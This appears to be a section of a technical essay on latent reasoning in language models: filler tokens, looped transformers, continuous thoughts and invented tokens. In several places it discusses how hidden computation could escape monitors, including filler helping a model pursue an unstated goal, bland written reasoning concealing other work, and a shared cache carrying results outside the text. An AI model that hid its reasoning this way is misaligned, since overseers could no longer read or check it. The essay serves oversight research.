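The 30-point arithmetic gain measured for Claude Opus 4.6 with filler is unreliable because Baherwani and colleagues discarded every response in which a model wrote out reasoning against instructions. With filler, Opus 4.6 did this about 90 percent of the time, mostly on harder problems, so the remaining responses came from easier ones. Opus 4.5 also wrote out reasoning, but its interface let the researchers prevent this by filling in the start of the answer, which lowered its arithmetic score with filler from 67 to 57 percent. With such controls, the largest gains they report are about 13 points.

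They call the effect "invisible reasoning", but some of their results suggest that filler can help without being used to reason about the question. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, multiplication problems without solved examples. Adding counting tokens raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. Accuracy was still 60.7 percent when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, so in that case those positions can't have been used to work on the problem. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or moved the answer to a more favourable position.

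The type of filler also mattered more than would be expected if filler only gave models extra room to compute. On multiplication, the filler types that hurt Qwen3-235B most when it had no examples helped it most when it had five or ten. The score of a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6 percent to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because it stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs. Almost every type of filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, which fits the extra-room explanation better.

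Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler mostly failed. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly favor certain fillers, such as the words of the NATO alphabet, but using them gave it no lasting advantage. Goyal's results with pause tokens also suggest that this ability is hard to add late in training, though Galashov and colleagues got gains from fine-tuning alone. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can help a model pursue a goal it never states in its output.

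### What the dots contain

A rise in accuracy can't distinguish computation about the question from a side effect of the longer prompt. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, therefore examined the hidden states at filler positions in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four tasks and first checked that filler helped:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
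|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number (the age at which Mozart died plus 93) | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| The sum of two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or an element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

(Kimi K2's equations were slightly easier.) On the sum of two atomic numbers, counting filler changed about 9 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right. The net gain was smaller than that, so filler must also have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

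Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks. This is expected if the model uses the filler positions to process the question, because the causal mask prevents a position from attending to later tokens. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the word "pause" repeated many times. Placing the repeated words after the question raised multiplication accuracy by about 9 points, compared with 1.6 points when they came before it.

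Adding filler dots also changed the attention patterns in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, at most 15.8 percent of the answer position's attention went to the question, at layer 40. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4 percent, while 13 to 18 percent went to the filler positions, which in turn attended to the question. Information from the question seemed to reach the answer through the filler instead of directly.

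Next, they applied the logit lens to the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number appeared most strongly in the first few dots and the second number in later ones. When the model got the answer right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. When it got the answer wrong, the sum was missing but both numbers were usually still there, so the model had recalled them but failed to add them.

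To test whether the answer depended on these contents, they took two questions with the same given number but different facts, and copied the KV cache entries at 100 dots from the first run into the second. Copying them typically raised the first question's answer from the 96th to the 11th most likely token in the second run. The model output that answer in 13 percent of cases, and in 22 percent when the first run had been right and the second wrong.

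Complete swaps were rare, perhaps because the answer position still had access to the original question. But the first question's answer rose so far that the dots must have held information specific to that question. A more selective transplant supports this, using pairs of questions about the sum of two atomic numbers that differed only in the first number. Transplanting all 53 filler positions raised the answer to the question they came from by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens had found the first number raised it by 65, and transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12.

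This is consistent with the masking result, because the models and tasks were different. Filler seems to help in more than one way, so a gain on one task is weak evidence of what the dots do on another.

Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on the chain of equations. With written steps, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order across the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over many positions. This is the pattern expected if the dots add width but not depth, although the evidence is a visual comparison of averages on a single task.

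Kimi K2.5, a later model, could also write the filler itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 percent when it wrote 25 counting tokens before answering. Unlike ordinary written reasoning, these tokens add no serial depth, because the numbers are the same for every question and so carry no result back to the first layer.

An overseer with access to the hidden states can recover much of this work. Brauer and colleagues collected the tokens that the logit lens found at the dots, removed those common to all questions, and gave the top 50 to another language model. Without access to the question, that model named the hidden intermediate values in its first two guesses in 82 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the task and model. Part of that success came from context. On the sum of two atomic numbers, the rate for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82 to 36 percent when the list contained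 only numbers and no fragments of element names. The researchers also scored only questions that the model had answered correctly, and every hidden value had a short name, such as a number or a city, so a plan or a motive would be harder to find this way.

### Ordinary words as positions

Ordinary words could serve as filler just as dots do. When a model writes "let me check this step carefully", each token adds a position where the full stack of layers runs, whatever the words mean. Those positions could hold intermediate results unrelated to checking the step. Pfau and colleagues conclude that reasoning text can serve purely as computational capacity, in which case it is uninformative at best and misleading at worst.

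So far, computation at filler positions seems to account for a small part of what written reasoning does. On Baherwani and colleagues' problems, the gains from filler were small compared with those from a written chain of thought. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler on a task that needs many serial steps, accuracy fell to chance, as one would expect if extra positions can't supply depth. Work that splits into independent parts doesn't need that depth, so a model comparing many options could evaluate most of them at the positions of a long, bland paragraph and write about only one.

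This also makes tests of faithfulness harder to interpret. When researchers cut a model's reasoning short, they remove positions as well as words, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the words mattered. Replacing the words with an equal number of dots keeps the positions, but as the list of animals showed, unsuitable filler can make the model answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

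The masking experiment suggests another test, in which researchers would leave the reasoning text in place but block attention from its positions to the question. When answering, the model could still use the written words, but not anything it had worked out about the question at those positions. The test wouldn't fully separate the two, because the model can make little of a sentence such as "so the second one must be larger" at positions where it has no access to what is being compared.

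## Layers run more than once

Filler positions give a forward pass more room but no more serial depth. A looped transformer gets more depth by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers also call this recurrent depth. A typical design has three parts:

- Entry layers process the input once.
- A shared block of layers runs R times, each time starting from the hidden states that the previous run produced.
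- Exit layers turn the final hidden states into a prediction of the next token.

The number of layers a token passes through is therefore

entry + R × block + exit.

In the digit puzzle, a block that does one lookup per run would take six runs to get from 3 to 7, and the five digits in between would never appear in the text.

Some designs have no entry or exit layers and repeat the whole stack. These are four open models at their usual settings:

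| Model | Entry | Block | Runs | Exit | Layers applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 2 | 4 | 32 | 2 | 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 44 |

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two Ouro models. The technical report *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model that runs one stack of layers twice. The figure of 22 layers comes from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

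Looping could help with two-hop questions on which an ordinary model identifies the bridge entity too late. For example, if a model identifies Texas only after the layers that map states to capitals, those layers could use it when the stack runs a second time. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand, copying late hidden states back into earlier layers.

### Cheaper weights, but not cheaper computation

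A looped model needs fewer parameters because it stores each shared layer once. One layout in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) has two entry layers, a block of ten layers that runs twice, and two exit layers. It stores 14 layers but applies 24, so it needs 58.3 percent of the parameters that 24 separate layers would need, excluding the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors.

Reusing layers saves almost no computation. Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in its entry and exit layers and another 1.5 billion in the block it repeats. With 32 runs of that block, it does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters. The runs also have to happen one after another, so each one adds to the waiting time (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

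The KV cache doesn't shrink either, because the hidden states entering a layer differ on each run and the layer computes new keys and values each time. Unless the runs share entries, Huginn at 32 runs needs 132 sets of keys and values for every token, although it has only eight layers. Halloran (2026) found in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* that the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory, and that fixing the software bugs in the released model wasn't enough to make it usable for agentic tasks on a Mac. Processing the prompt in chunks let him fit 2.7 times as much text into 32 gigabytes.

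Nanbeige's developers tried having the runs share one cache, but looping then helped less, so they kept separate caches. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needed all four caches while reading the prompt but only one while writing its reply. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Ouro-1.4B scored 78.92 percent with the full cache, 78.85 percent with only the fourth run's keys and values, and 18.73 percent with only the first run's.

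### Choosing the number of loops

The simplest approach is to run the layers a fixed number of times. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because further passes brought only marginal gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Ouro's developers began with eight, saw sudden jumps in the training loss, and cut the number to four.

Geiping and colleagues instead drew a random number of runs for each training step, with a mean of about 32, so that users of Huginn can choose the number later. To keep such a long computation stable, they feed the block the entry layers' output at the start of every run, along with the state from the previous run. The first run starts from random noise, which encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point. According to Raschka, Huginn can also stop early on a token when two successive runs give nearly the same prediction. Its scores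 on HellaSwag, a text-completion test, level off after about eight runs, while its scores on maths and coding keep improving with more.

Other models learn when to stop repeating layers. *Universal Transformers* (2018), the original paper on the idea, repeats a single layer. After each run, as Raschka explains, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability. The model adds up each position's probabilities over successive runs and stops processing that position when the total passes a threshold. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) uses a router, a small network that reads a token's hidden state. In one version, the router assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. In another, a router selects the tokens to process at each pass, and the others drop out. In that paper, larger models often did better with looping, especially on smaller training budgets, but the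 smallest models did better without it.

Ouro has an exit gate, which produces a probability λ of stopping after each run. The chance of having stopped by run n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ),

and the model takes its answer from the first run at which this passes a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the totals are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.91. A threshold of 0.5 then stops the model after two runs, and a threshold of 0.9 after three.

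Without a correction, such a gate tends to select the last run every time, because later runs predict better. Those runs then get more of the training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a term in the training objective that rewards spreading the probability over all four runs. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue as long as each run still improves the prediction by more than a small margin.

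On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model scored about 66 percent with the gate, using an average of 2.5 runs, and about 67 percent with four runs for every question. But Raschka notes that the implementation released on Hugging Face computes all four runs before picking one, so it saves no computation.

More runs than a model trained with can make it worse. The reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B scored as follows on AIME 2025, a maths competition for strong high-school students:

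| Runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2% | 41% | 51% | 50% | 24% |

So the number of loops isn't yet a dial that an operator can turn up for harder problems, at least not on this model.

### What loops add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal's log-depth transformers for tasks such as the puzzle with changing tables are looped models, with a block that runs about log₂ n times on an input of n tokens. The same approach can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of m points, if the model also gets m³ padding tokens. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this path problem on inputs of every length.

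A model of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if it writes a logarithmic number of tokens or its width grows polynomially, so in this range looping the layers adds more computational power than either. Each run through the layers updates every position at once and passes whole hidden states to the next run, while a written token extends the text by one symbol.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training ordinary models, with separate layers, to track rearrangements of five objects. A model needed about 4.8 extra layers to handle sequences twice as long. Doubling its width let it handle only about seven more items.

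*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped model can also, in theory, imitate a written chain of thought. If the model blocks the right updates, each run adds one more thought, stored as a hidden state instead of a word. But imitating a chain of 10,000 tokens would take about 10,000 runs, and Nanbeige runs its layers only twice. A logarithmic number of loops probably can't replace long written reasoning in general. Written reasoning of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, but log-depth transformers can do so only if P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

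### Why separate layers can do more

An unrolled loop is an ordinary transformer in which some layers have identical weights. A model with 96 separate layers could therefore compute anything a looped model computes with 96 layer applications. The reverse isn't true, because separate layers can specialise.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions for tasks with a fixed number of internal states, reusing layers takes more layer applications than using separate ones. Their looped model has a block of eight layers and nine exit layers. On an input of 1,024 tokens, the block runs ten times, for a total of 89 layer applications including the exit layers. With separate layers, 45 are enough. A shared block has to compute which round it is in, while a separate layer can have that information built into its weights. The looped model stores only 17 layers, though, and can handle longer inputs by running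 more rounds.

Looping also does not increase the number of facts a model can store. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, and the models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. In separate experiments, they compared looped models with ordinary models that applied the same number of layers without reusing any, and trained both on the same 20 billion tokens. When the looped models ran their layers four times, the ordinary models scored 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher on average across six benchmarks, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

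That comparison gives the ordinary model far more parameters. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, matches the two models more closely. Its looped model runs the middle half of the layers twice, narrows the hidden states to offset the extra computation, and adds parameters elsewhere to restore the total. From fitted curves, *SMELT* estimates that the looped design needs 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to predict text as well as the ordinary one. Looping may therefore be a sensible use of limited training compute, even though adding a separate layer improves a model more than repeating an existing one.

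Being able to represent a method isn't the same as learning it, and repeated layers sometimes make learning easier. Zhu and colleagues trained models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions in a single pass, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 23. On expressions with 24 operations, the scores were:

| Model | Layers applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 12 | 34.8% |
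| 6 layers, run twice | 12 | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 12 | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 11.0% |

The task applies the same few rules repeatedly, and a model with shared layers has to learn them only once. Looped models also needed fewer training examples to answer three-hop questions about invented people. Zhu and colleagues caution that their 24-layer comparison model did surprisingly badly on that task, perhaps because of chance or poor tuning.

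Ouro's developers conclude that loops improve how a model combines knowledge, not how much it has. Their breakdown of MMLU scores supports this only loosely. Running the layers four times instead of once raised Ouro's accuracy in elementary mathematics from 31 to 79 percent, and in global facts only from 36 to 39. But accuracy in world religions, surely a matter of knowledge, rose from 42 to 73 percent, while abstract algebra rose from 27 to 36. Ouro never learned to give its best answer after one run, so part of the gain in every subject may come from letting the model finish its computation.

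### Looking for steps inside the loop

A looped model applies the same layers repeatedly, so it might do one step of reasoning per run. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in Huginn. They gave it problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and ran its repeated layers 16 times. If Huginn worked step by step, the 6 should become prominent in its hidden states first and the 7 some runs later.

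Lu and colleagues read the states with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes a state through Huginn's two exit layers. On 67 problems the model got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the rankings over the first few runs, with the final answer usually ahead from the start. Around the sixth run, the intermediate result moved ahead in most examples. This might mean that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but they didn't pursue this.

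The lenses' output also depended heavily on the layer where they were applied. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the first layer, the results were nearly reversed. A monitor that used one lens throughout would get arithmetic from some layers and nonsense from others.

This is weak evidence against hidden steps. Huginn solved only 19 percent of the full set of such problems, and the 67 that remained after filtering all had single-digit results. A model may remember the answer to 2 × 3 + 1, or compute it within one run of the block. Claude Opus 4.5 showed three intermediate results in order on a longer expression, but it is a much stronger model, and the researchers used a different lens. Lu and colleagues accept that a latent chain may exist in a form too subtle or spread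 out for their tools to detect, and suggest activation patching as a next step.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence that Huginn didn't learn to do in its loops what it does in writing. Without written reasoning, its score on GSM8K rose from 3.11 percent with four runs of the looped layers to 4.93 percent with 32, and stayed flat up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 runs, it scored 24.87 percent under strict marking and 38.13 percent under lenient marking.

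Ouro is easier to read in one respect, because it is trained to predict the next token after every run, so an observer can see a provisional answer each time. Zhu and colleagues used these answers to argue that Ouro's hidden reasoning is more faithful than a written chain of thought. They asked Ouro-1.4B whether each of 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and compared the answers after each run. Only 551 of the answers after the second run matched those after the third, and 361 matched those after the fourth. Probes on the state at the end of one run couldn't reliably predict the next run's answer. Zhu and colleagues infer that the model reaches its answer as it loops, rather than justifying one it already has.

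The later runs clearly change the answer, but that isn't enough to show faithfulness. Provisional answers contain no reasons to compare with the computation that produced them. The agreement figure of 361 in 1,000 is also oddly low, since two coin flips would match half the time on a yes-or-no question. Perhaps the model mostly leaned towards "yes" after two runs and towards "no" after four, whatever the question. Zhu and colleagues write that they can't manipulate the latent reasoning, but researchers routinely patch hidden states in ordinary transformers. The same test on Ouro would show whether a state between runs carries a particular intermediate result.

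### Reinforcement learning on the loops

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to make better use of its loops. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro without success. Their software for generating practice answers quickly required a fixed number of layers, but Ouro can stop looping early. Always running four loops solved that problem but didn't improve the scores. The researchers suggest that such small models may have had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

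*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports better results from rewarding the path of hidden states through the loops as well as the outcome. The looped model Ouro-2.6B, trained this way, solved eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2026 (26.7 percent), while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model trained with a standard method, solved one (3.33 percent). The looped model also used more computation per token, as the paper acknowledges.

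The comparison changes both the model and the training method, so it can't show how much the new reward contributed. The ordinary model's score is also suspiciously low. Zhu and colleagues had measured Qwen3-4B at 51 percent on the previous year's contest, so the later test probably used a different version of the model or much tighter conditions. If the method does work, it trains hidden states that nobody reads, and rewarding them for being useful does nothing to keep them interpretable.

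### More computation between two tokens

Looping doesn't remove the written reasoning. Although *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) trains loops to replace a written chain, the reasoning versions of Ouro still write one, and the loops do extra work before each of its tokens. With T reasoning tokens, the longest chain of serial steps becomes

(T + 1) × (entry + R × block + exit).

If one run of the block can do three lookups in the digit puzzle, four runs might do twelve, and the model would need to write only every twelfth digit.

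An ordinary model with four times as many layers could leave the same gaps. Raschka makes a similar point about GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looping, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. He says more capable models have always needed fewer tokens for the same problem, and he sees no strong evidence that looped models write misleading reasoning more often than others. That seems right, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested whether a looped model's written reasoning matches its computation. Loops also make the number of stored layers a poor guide to depth. Huginn stores eight layers, but a token passes through 132.

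Sharing the cache between runs could matter more for oversight than the loops themselves. With separate caches, the first run at a new position reads only what the first run computed at earlier positions, so a late result can get back to an early layer only through a written token, as in an ordinary transformer. When Ouro keeps only the fourth run's keys and values, the first run at the next position reads those instead, so a late result goes back to the start of the computation as a vector, without passing through the text.

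In Ouro-1.4B, each new token could extend such a hidden chain by up to 72 layers, or three runs of 24. The chain could keep growing for as long as the model writes, regardless of which words it produces. Zhu and colleagues introduced cache sharing to save memory when the model is in use, so Ouro presumably never learned to use the chain. A model trained with a shared cache could learn to do so.

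## Continuous thoughts and invented tokens

Sharing one cache between Ouro's runs saves memory and, as a side effect, returns late results to the first layer as vectors. Other designs send vectors back on purpose. The simplest use continuous thoughts, in which the last layer's hidden state replaces the written token as the next input.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. In this mode, the program skips the unembedding and the random draw and feeds each final hidden state back in at the first layer. After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to text. Each thought adds as much serial depth as a written token would, because both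 start again at the first layer.

A pretrained model has never received such inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Training begins with ordinary worked solutions. In the first stage, thoughts replace the first written step. In the second stage, they replace the first two steps, and so on. With two thoughts per step, a three-step solution in the second stage consists of four thoughts, the third written step and the answer. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what follows.

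Gradients, which training uses to work out how to change each weight, can pass through a hidden state but not through the random choice of a word. Training can therefore use the error in the answer to adjust every thought that led to it. Training with these thoughts is slower, because an example with six of them needs seven forward passes one after another, while ordinary training processes all the tokens of a solution at once.

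Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and included several variants to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| Version of GPT-2 | Grade-school maths | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
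| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" introduced ProsQA, a logic test. The model reads a list of rules about made-up categories and has to find the one chain of rules that leads to an answer, among many that don't.

On maths, Coconut's continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than pause tokens trained in the same stages. This is good evidence that the vectors carried something useful, since pause tokens add positions but don't feed a vector back to the first layer. On ProsQA, the model did almost as well with nothing in place of the removed steps, so most of Coconut's advantage on that test must have come from the staged training and very little from the thoughts.

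### Other ways to pass something on

CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues published in 2025, also feeds hidden states back, after running each one through a small trained network. It trains in a single stage, with a model that writes its reasoning learning alongside one that uses continuous thoughts. The second model is trained to match the first's hidden states at certain points and to give the right answer. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this encourages the hidden chain to take on the stepwise structure of the written one. Gradients flow through the continuous thoughts, as in Coconut, and the second model writes only the answer as text.

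Soft Thinking needs no training, so the question of gradients doesn't arise. At each step, it feeds in a mixture of token vectors. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, write the next input as

Σ p(k) × e(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the model gives to token k, e(k) is the vector for that token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 1 a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for 6 plus 0.3 times the vector for 1. No sampled text remains, but an observer can list the likeliest token at every step and get something close to an ordinary chain of thought. A related method, SoftCoT, gets its vectors from a second, smaller model and trains only the projection that translates them, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes.

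In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) keep discrete tokens but use ones that have no meaning in any human language. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens to the vocabulary. The model produces a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens, then responds in ordinary language. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, as a word would, but can carry at most six bits because there are only 64 to choose from.

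The new tokens start with random vectors, so the model has to learn a use for them. In the first phase of training, each example contains a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. An attention mask lets the new tokens attend to the written solution but prevents the answer from doing so, so the solution can affect the answer only through the hidden states at the new tokens. In the second phase, the written solution is removed, and the model generates its own strings of new tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answers. After three rounds of both phases, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores its responses. Gradients from the answer reach the hidden states at the new tokens but can't pass through the choice of token, so the model has to learn those choices from its own samples and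 the scores.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the ordinary text and adds a vector to it. The model samples a word as usual, and the program then combines that word with the top-layer state that produced it. *Full-bandwidth transformer* gives the combined input as

(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e),

where h is the hidden state, e is the word's vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The state supplies the content, and the word determines how much of each number gets through. This adds less than 1 percent to the computation per token.

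Training such a model exactly would mean processing every text one token at a time, because each state depends on the one before. The researchers approximate this by processing the whole text several times. The first pass is ordinary. They then shift all the final states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run the layers again at all positions at once. Gradients from later passes flow back into the earlier states. With k passes, the model trains on chains of k − 1 feedback steps. A model trained with only one and two passes became unstable when run with more. Adding a third pass in 3 percent of training batches kept the loss flat through 30 feedback steps, though the researchers don't know why so few passes are enough.

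*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* avoids the repeated passes. An existing language model supplies a state for every position in advance, and the new model learns to predict the next state along with the next token. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds feedback to an already pretrained model by training it on a few billion more tokens. It also reports that filler adds serial computation in such a model, because a state passes from each dot to the next.

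### Several branches in one vector

Suppose that every dax is both a wug and a zug, that every wug is a blicket, and that Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that reasons in writing has to write either "wug" or "zug" next, and "zug" is a dead end. A vector could contain both, as half the wug direction plus half the zug direction. Attention in the next pass could then match the rules about wugs and zugs at the same time and retrieve everything two steps from dax.

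Researchers call this superposition. Repeated over several steps, it would amount to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that transformers can find paths through networks more efficiently this way, so the idea is sound in theory.

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut keeps several branches open and drops the bad ones as it goes. They interrupted the model after one continuous thought, made it continue in words, and looked at the probabilities of the first category it would name. In one example with four possible next categories, the most likely one got only 0.33. After two thoughts, the model put 0.87 on a category on a different branch. They also found that accuracy on ProsQA rose as they replaced more of the written steps with thoughts.

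Spreading probability over several candidates is a search only if the next step uses those candidates. Any language model gives some probability to several next words before it writes one, and the spread may only reflect uncertainty.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave a trained Coconut model only the question, without any continuous thoughts. It still got 96.6 percent of ProsQA right, compared with 99.0 percent with six thoughts. When they read the hidden states at each thought, the final answer was dominant from the first one onward. In a model that wrote its reasoning, the correct next category was dominant until the last step, when the final answer took over. Coconut apparently worked out the answer while processing the question and then repeated it from thought to thought.

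In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) got the same result with Coconut and CODI, on ProsQA and on an easier logic test. The models rarely needed any of their thoughts to reach a final answer, while models with written reasoning needed between 47 and 98 percent of their steps. This suggests another explanation for the rise in accuracy that Hao and colleagues saw. If the model already has the answer, any further step it has to write could introduce a false rule and lead it to a wrong answer.

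The same test gives even worse results for mixtures of tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and replaced the mixture with its most likely token at every fiftieth step. The hidden states hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But most of the weight in the mixtures was typically on one token already. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of 95 percent one token and 5 percent another. These averages can't rule out that the model handles a few open choices differently, but when the researchers looked at steps with high entropy, the alternatives were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks.

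Superposition did seem to appear in models that had never learned ordinary language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

In the two-layer model, the thoughts represented both the correct next step and other possible ones. That model has too little depth to find the path in one pass, so it has to use its thoughts. A 12-layer model has enough depth for a shortcut and learned one instead, although this made it less accurate than the small models.

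The researchers give a second reason why pretrained models fail to keep branches open. Predicting text teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers, and Coconut feeds back the output of the last layer. One vector can hold several branches, and small models can learn to search this way when they need to, but neither of these 2026 studies found a pretrained language model doing it.

### Accuracy compared with written reasoning

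Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared all the versions on two small models. They trained each version themselves, except that for CODI with GPT-2 on maths they used the model its developers had released. This makes for a fairer comparison than numbers from separate papers:

| Model and task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, maths | 16.8% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
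| GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.0% | 74.2% | 98.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, maths | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 87.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

On maths, CODI matched written reasoning with GPT-2 and fell 3 points short of it with Llama. Coconut scored 35.7 percent with Llama, 24 points short of written reasoning, but CODI's developers had got 45.3 percent from it in the same setting, so the method may be better than the lower score suggests. The maths problems have known solutions of one to eight steps, and the written solutions were only about 30 tokens long, so there was little text to save.

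These models had also trained on different data. For example, the immediate-answer model never saw a worked solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained further models that each learned all three ways of answering from the same data. On both logic tests, continuous thoughts had almost no advantage over answering immediately. In maths, written reasoning beat continuous thoughts by 3.5 to 29.3 points, and continuous thoughts beat an immediate answer by more than a point in only one of four cases, CODI on GPT-2. The original single-mode models did change their maths answers when the researchers cut their thoughts short, so learning three modes together may have led the new models to make little use of continuous thoughts.

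Latent methods tended to fall further behind written reasoning as models grew beyond 1 billion parameters. A June 2026 paper claims the first exception, a looped model that matches the accuracy of written reasoning at 3 billion. The model sets aside blocks of positions for its reasoning steps and repeatedly runs its layers over all of them in parallel. In training, each position has to predict the matching token of a written solution. The model finished its reasoning phase 2.5 times as fast as one that wrote compact equations and 6.9 times as fast as one that wrote sentences. Both the loops and the token-by-token training proved essential. The method is among those that tie hidden steps most closely to human-written ones, and 3 billion parameters is still tiny compared with a frontier model.

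Invented tokens work on somewhat larger models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens per question, including the response, in brackets:

| Test | Fine-tuned without reasoning | Written reasoning with reinforcement learning | Invented tokens with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.8% (394) | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions, F1 score) | 51.3 (331) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
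| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 39.4% (499) | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% (2,745) | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) |

The savings on the first three tests are impressive. On AIME, the model can't have done most of its reasoning in invented tokens, because it is limited to 128 of them. More than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must be ordinary text, which presumably includes worked steps.

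The comparison with written reasoning is also weak. Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen's built-in thinking mode to keep the conditions equal. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 51 percent on the same contest in Zhu and colleagues' comparison with Ouro, twice what either method reached here. The model without reasoning was not trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the gain over it may come from that training rather than from the new tokens.

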